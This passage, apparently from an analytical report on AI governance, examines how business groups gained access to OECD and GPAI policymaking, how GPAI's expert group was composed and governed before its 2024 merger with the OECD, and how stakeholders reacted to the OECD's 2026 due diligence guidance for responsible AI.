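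This access is now routine. Business at OECD has its own Digital Policy Committee, separate from the OECD committee of the same name. According to Business at OECD's *Innovation and Technology* page, the business committee meets online twice a month. Its members attend the OECD committee's twice-yearly meetings and related sessions of ministers, working parties and expert groups. It also arranges regular discussions between technical experts from companies and the OECD. As long as companies keep paying staff to attend, this frequent contact lets business comment on an idea long before it reaches a formal draft.

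The most substantial product of this work was a project that Business at OECD began in 2021 on applying the Principles. Meta, formerly Facebook, suggested it, according to an article on the OECD's AI blog. The project leaders interviewed companies about tools they already used and considered how these could help put the Principles into practice. The case studies covered seven companies: AXA, Amazon Web Services, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, NEC and PwC. Meta discussed tools for explaining AI systems, for example, while the insurer AXA looked at fairness and NEC at quality and robustness.

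The Principles are general, so starting from existing practice helps engineers see what "transparency" requires of a particular product. However, a company that chooses which of its own tools to describe is unlikely to choose its failures. The companies did discuss difficulties as well as successes, but interviews with them are no substitute for an outside check on whether people affected by the systems were treated fairly. The project leaders also told governments that regulators should know what is "practical and feasible for businesses" and understand the trade-offs companies face.

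Business at OECD published the results with recommendations to governments, including a "holistic approach to AI regulation". McNeil cites the report as one of the channels through which large technology companies spread their ideas. He dates it to 2024, but Business at OECD lists it under 29 July 2022. His point is stronger here than for the Principles themselves, because one can trace each step, which is not possible for any phrase in the 2019 text. A company proposed the project, other large companies supplied the examples, and the findings were meant to feed into the OECD's public database of tools for trustworthy AI. It is not known whether governments changed any policy as a result.

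Some of the same people have stayed involved throughout. O'Brien, the IBM employee who sat in the 2018–19 group, later co-chaired an OECD working group on trustworthy AI for two years and chaired Business at OECD's steering group on AI. Business nominated him for GPAI's Steering Group in 2025. Such continuity helps an organisation remember earlier compromises and keep its contacts among officials. Small campaign groups that depend on grants would find it harder to keep one person working on a subject for seven years.

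The message has changed little in that time. In January 2018, before the expert group existed, Business at OECD's *Business priorities for OECD action* (2018) urged governments to apply existing competition guidance to digital markets instead of seeking "entirely new approaches". A February 2026 paper called for cooperation on AI policies that support "market-driven innovation". At the GPAI Council meeting in New Delhi that month, Business at OECD asked for "proportionate and enabling" regulation and for investment in computing power, access to data and skills. Its representative was Ulrik Knudsen of the software company Netcompany, who co-chairs Business at OECD's digital committee.

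## GPAI's expert group before and after the 2024 merger

From 2020 to 2024 GPAI had its own expert group, the Multistakeholder Expert Group (MEG), in which industry held a larger share of the places than in the group that prepared the AI Principles. The MEG's members worked in four smaller groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Industry had about 2.6 experts for every one from civil society. Rules adopted in 2022 still gave the two sectors equal seats and votes on the committee that linked the experts to governments, but the 2024 merger ended those votes.

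### Who the experts were

GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023) gives each sector's share of the 150 experts. The table adds the approximate number of experts from each sector and the seats reserved for each sector on GPAI's Steering Committee.

| Sector | Share of experts, 2023 | Approximate number | Reserved expert seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 56% | 84 | 1 |
| Industry | 21% | 31 or 32 | 1 |
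| Civil society | 8% | 12 | 1 |
| International organisations | 7% | 10 or 11 | 1 |
| Government | 6% | 9 | 0 (governments had six seats of their own) |
| Trade unions | 2% | 3 | 1 |

Industry's advantage falls to 2.1 to one if unions are counted with civil society. Scientists made up more than half of the group, so companies could not win a vote of the whole group without support from some scientists. GPAI wrote that "a better balance should be achieved" after complaining about the shortage of experts from poorer countries, but its stated reason was that all stakeholders needed to collaborate, so it probably also meant balance between sectors.

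The industry members on GPAI's 2022 list included people from IBM, DeepMind, LinkedIn, Sony and Anthropic, but also from IKEA and several small start-ups. Large technology companies therefore held far fewer than a fifth of the places. Palmer Luckey of Anduril, an American weapons maker, sat in the future of work group, although GPAI does not work on national defence. Civil society members came from organisations such as AlgorithmWatch in Germany, Transparência Brasil and the Africa Digital Rights Hub in Ghana. The 2023 list no longer included the members from Anthropic, DeepMind, Anduril and AlgorithmWatch, but it had a new member from OpenAI.

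GPAI's lists name each expert's employer but not the sector GPAI assigned them to, and some experts are hard to classify. Iris Plöger worked for the Federation of German Industries, a non-profit association that represents companies. Robert Atkinson's Information Technology and Innovation Foundation is a think tank that usually favours light regulation of technology. The World Economic Forum, which had two people in the responsible AI group, is a non-profit organisation that large companies pay to join. Inma Martínez, who became the MEG's chair in late 2022, taught at universities in London and Spain and also advised governments and companies.

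People also moved between sectors. Nozha Boujemaa, the INRIA researcher who had moderated one of the 2018–19 subgroups, was at IKEA by 2022. Because there were only about 12 civil society experts, classifying a few people differently changes the ratio of industry to civil society experts considerably. Counting three of the civil society experts as industry would raise it from 2.6 to about 3.8, and the reverse would lower it to 1.9.

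The balance also varied between working groups. When the responsible AI group had 30 members, 17% (about five people) worked in the private sector and 13% (about four) worked for non-profit organisations, according to the OECD's *Responsible Development, Use and Governance of AI Working Group Report* (2025). The innovation and commercialisation group was closer to business, and its 2023 membership list includes five company chief executives.

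### How GPAI appointed them

Business at OECD and CSISAC had no right to nominate members of the MEG. Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), each GPAI member could nominate up to three experts, and anyone with relevant expertise could apply. The Steering Committee recommended candidates, and the Executive Council, on which every member government had a representative, appointed them for renewable three-year terms. The number of experts could not exceed six times the number of GPAI members, so with 29 members, governments could nominate up to 87 of a maximum of 174 experts.

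Both bodies were required to work towards a balance between science, industry, unions, civil society and international organisations. They also had to balance government nominees against people who had nominated themselves. The terms set no quotas, and the 2023 figures suggest the requirement had little effect on the numbers, though the rules were then only a year old. Self-nomination let a small campaign group apply without finding a government to support it, but GPAI, like the OECD, did not pay its experts.

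Experts had to declare on joining that they had no conflict of interest. They also had to avoid apparent and potential conflicts, and to withdraw from any decision in which they had a personal stake. The Executive Council could stop inviting an expert who broke these rules. The terms did not define a conflict or require experts to publish their financial interests. GPAI can hardly have meant to exclude employees of AI companies, since it wanted their knowledge, but on a strict reading of the rule, any of them who helped to write advice on AI regulation had a conflict from the start.

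### Equal seats and unequal numbers

The Steering Committee had 12 seats, six for governments and six for experts. The MEG's chair held one expert seat, and science, industry, civil society, unions and international organisations were guaranteed one each, regardless of their size. The three or so union experts therefore had as many reserved seats as the 84 scientists.

This protection had limits. A proposal that someone objected to needed a two-thirds majority, which meant eight votes when every seat was filled. The six experts could block such a proposal together, but no sector could do so alone. The holder of the union seat was also supposed to represent the views of all GPAI's experts, not only the unions'. If too few people stood for the seats, some would remain empty.

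A majority of the experts elected the MEG's chair, so the scientists could have decided the result by themselves. Yet the first chair, Joanna Shields, came from BenevolentAI, a British company that uses AI to develop drugs. She also co-chaired the Steering Committee. Under the 2022 rules, a chair from a company would have given industry two of the six expert seats. Industry was less prominent among the working group co-chairs. None of the eight in 2022 came from a large technology company, and one, Jeni Tennison, ran Connected by Data, a British non-profit campaign.

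Governments had the final say over GPAI's programme through the Executive Council, which approved the annual list of projects, but the experts alone were responsible for the contents of the reports. Each project had at least three leaders, all of whom had to approve its report. Any leader, whether from a company or a campaign group, could therefore veto the report. This makes the choice of project leaders at least as important as the MEG's overall composition.

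The MEG's recommendations do not suggest that companies controlled it. In 2022 it called for economic regulation to combat the concentration of data ownership, a subject on which Business at OECD had urged competition authorities to be cautious. It also wanted workers to have a strong say when their employers introduce AI. Its recommendation that governments consider either a formal framework for regulating AI or industry guidelines was more convenient for business. The recommendations were advisory, since GPAI's rules required GPAI to focus on putting the OECD's principles into practice rather than on developing high-level policy.

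### Outside money for projects

Companies could also have gained influence by funding projects. GPAI's terms did not exclude them from supporting approved projects, since members "or other contributors" could give money or in-kind support, usually through the centres in Montreal and Paris that ran the experts' work. Before accepting significant support, a centre had to inform the Executive Council and the Steering Committee, and any single member could stop the collaboration by objecting.

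This was a stronger safeguard than GPAI's usual two-thirds vote, but only governments and the EU could object. A civil society expert on the Steering Committee would have heard about a company's offer in advance and could have tried to persuade a government to block it.

Canada and France provided the basic funding for GPAI's projects. GPAI reported in 2023 that its new proposals needed more money than this, and it invited other member governments to adopt them.

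### Why GPAI joined the OECD

The immediate cause of the merger was a failed negotiation over GPAI's secretariat. The OECD hosted the secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. Talks on a replacement broke down, and the members extended the arrangement to 30 June 2024. According to GPAI's concept note on the merger (GPAI, 2024), a working group, initially with 18 members, then proposed two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or form a joint partnership with the OECD under the GPAI name. The Executive Council chose the joint partnership on 7 March 2024.

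The concept note does not explain why the talks failed, but Wyckoff's Brookings commentary describes longer-standing problems. Canada and France controlled the experts' work, which left other members with little sense of ownership. Other governments also found it nearly impossible to fund a centre belonging to a foreign state. To attract members, GPAI had let them expect that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. The resulting uncertainty led to frequent staff turnover. Wyckoff estimated that a new international body needs at least five to seven million dollars a year, guaranteed for five years.

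GPAI's own reports also show the frustration of experts who had expected to shape policy. In 2022 Shields urged governments to trust the experts and "let their knowledge and expertise guide us". Martínez (2023) wrote that some of the experts' work had been used in executive orders and AI directives, but she did not name any. She also reported that the MEG met to discuss generative AI in May 2023 after the United States asked for a quick analysis.

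The disputes that GPAI and Wyckoff describe were among governments, or between governments and experts of all kinds. Neither gives an imbalance between industry and civil society as a reason for the merger.

### What the merger changed

The table compares GPAI's 2022 rules with those in the concept note, which GPAI's Executive Council approved on 26 June 2024.

| | MEG, under the 2022 rules | Merged partnership, under the 2024 concept note |
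|---|---|---|
| Who nominates experts | Members, or the experts themselves | Members; the Secretariat can also invite people |
| Length of terms | Three years, renewable | No time limit planned |
| Who approves outputs | The project's leaders | The Plenary of member governments, by consensus |
| Role of business, civil society and unions | One expert seat each, with a vote, on the Steering Committee | Observers in the Plenary; places in a Steering Group that takes no decisions |
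| Experts' own projects | Published by GPAI with a disclaimer | A separate "affiliated" label, after members have had three weeks to comment |
| Outside support for projects | Allowed, but one member could block it | Still possible; the single-member veto does not reappear |
| Annual fee | €54,000 | €20,000 for members that do not pay into the OECD's core budget |

Business and civil society both lost their voting rights in the 2024 merger. Civil society probably lost more, because the old committee had given it the same weight as industry despite its much smaller numbers. No outside group has a vote in the new bodies, so business's greater resources matter more. However, company experts can no longer publish a report under the main GPAI name unless every government accepts it.

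Now that self-nomination has ended, a researcher or campaigner without official backing needs an invitation or a nomination, though the four advisory bodies can nominate experts to ONE AI. The OECD's July 2024 terms for that network make participation renewable every year, which differs from the length of service in the concept note. GPAI and the OECD planned to merge the MEG and ONE AI into a single community, and it is not clear which rule applies to people who came from the MEG.

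The conflict-of-interest rules have been weaker since the merger. The concept note contains none, but under the ONE AI terms participants are to avoid conflicts and the appearance of them, and to use their own judgement regardless of the interests of whoever nominated them. An expert with a conflict can withdraw from the discussion or appoint a temporary replacement, and the Secretariat and co-chairs deal with each case separately. Unlike GPAI's terms, these do not require a declaration in advance. Appointing a replacement also does little to resolve a conflict if a company employee sends a colleague.

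### The present expert community

The merged community has more than 500 experts, over three times as many as the MEG had in 2023. The OECD lists the experts' sectors on its GPAI page but does not give each sector's share, and it does not appear to have published a breakdown elsewhere. It is therefore impossible to say whether industry's advantage has grown or shrunk since the merger.

The OECD could probably produce the figures easily, because the experts' online profiles list their "stakeholder type". These labels would need checking, however. For example, one OECD profile lists an expert from the Partnership on AI under civil society. That organisation is a non-profit whose partners include many charities and universities, but large technology companies founded it.

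When the partnership prepares a report, the Secretariat first writes an outline with the relevant experts and asks the Steering Group and the Plenary for comments. It then drafts the full text in consultation with the experts, and the Plenary approves the result. The experts thus have their best chance to influence a report early on.

### How expert work became guidance for companies

The OECD's due diligence guidance for responsible AI is a recent example of how this works. Due diligence here means the steps a company takes to find, prevent and repair harm connected with its business. According to the OECD's foreword, the guidance is based on the work of the Expert Group on AI Risk and Accountability, whose more than 100 members come from governments, civil society, workers' organisations, and large and small companies. Two working parties of government delegates oversaw the project, one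 on AI governance and one on responsible business conduct. CSISAC, TUAC, Business at OECD and OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, gave feedback on the text. The OECD's digital policy and investment committees approved the guidance on 26 January 2026 (OECD, 2026).

The unions and civil society were disappointed. In TUAC's *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, its general secretary, Veronica Nilsson, regretted that the guidance does not set out the particular risks AI poses to workers or how companies should deal with them. She also objected that it limits affected people to being informed and consulted, with no mention of collective bargaining. OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* complains similarly about missing harms after two years of advocacy. But OECD Watch thought the guidance useful, partly because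 it covers investors and users of AI as well as developers, and it praised the emphasis on engaging with affected people that TUAC found too weak.

The criticism is fair on the main point, although the guidance's introduction mentions harmful labour practices in services such as preparing data for AI systems, and a later box gives examples of high-risk uses. The OECD says it took a "risk-agnostic approach to remain evergreen", meaning that a fixed list of risks would go out of date. That is a reasonable argument for a text meant to last, but the approach gives companies considerable discretion because each identifies its own priorities, and the guidance's first stated objective is to support innovation, investment and growth.

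The foreword does not record what each group asked for or who proposed the risk-agnostic approach. Business may have wanted it, but governments that disagreed about which risks to name may have wanted it too. The public record shows only that all sides had access and that two of them disliked part of the result.

Business also had complaints about access. While the AI guidance was being prepared, Business at OECD, TUAC and OECD Watch published a *Joint statement* (2025) asking the working party on responsible business conduct to admit them to almost all its discussions and give them a say in setting its agenda. They also wanted four weeks to comment on drafts, because short deadlines, sometimes around holidays, had made it hard to respond properly. The statement does not mention the AI guidance, but this working party was one of the two that oversaw it. Business at OECD and TUAC had earlier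 told evaluators that they were satisfied with their part in the digital committee, so even business's access varies from one OECD committee to another.
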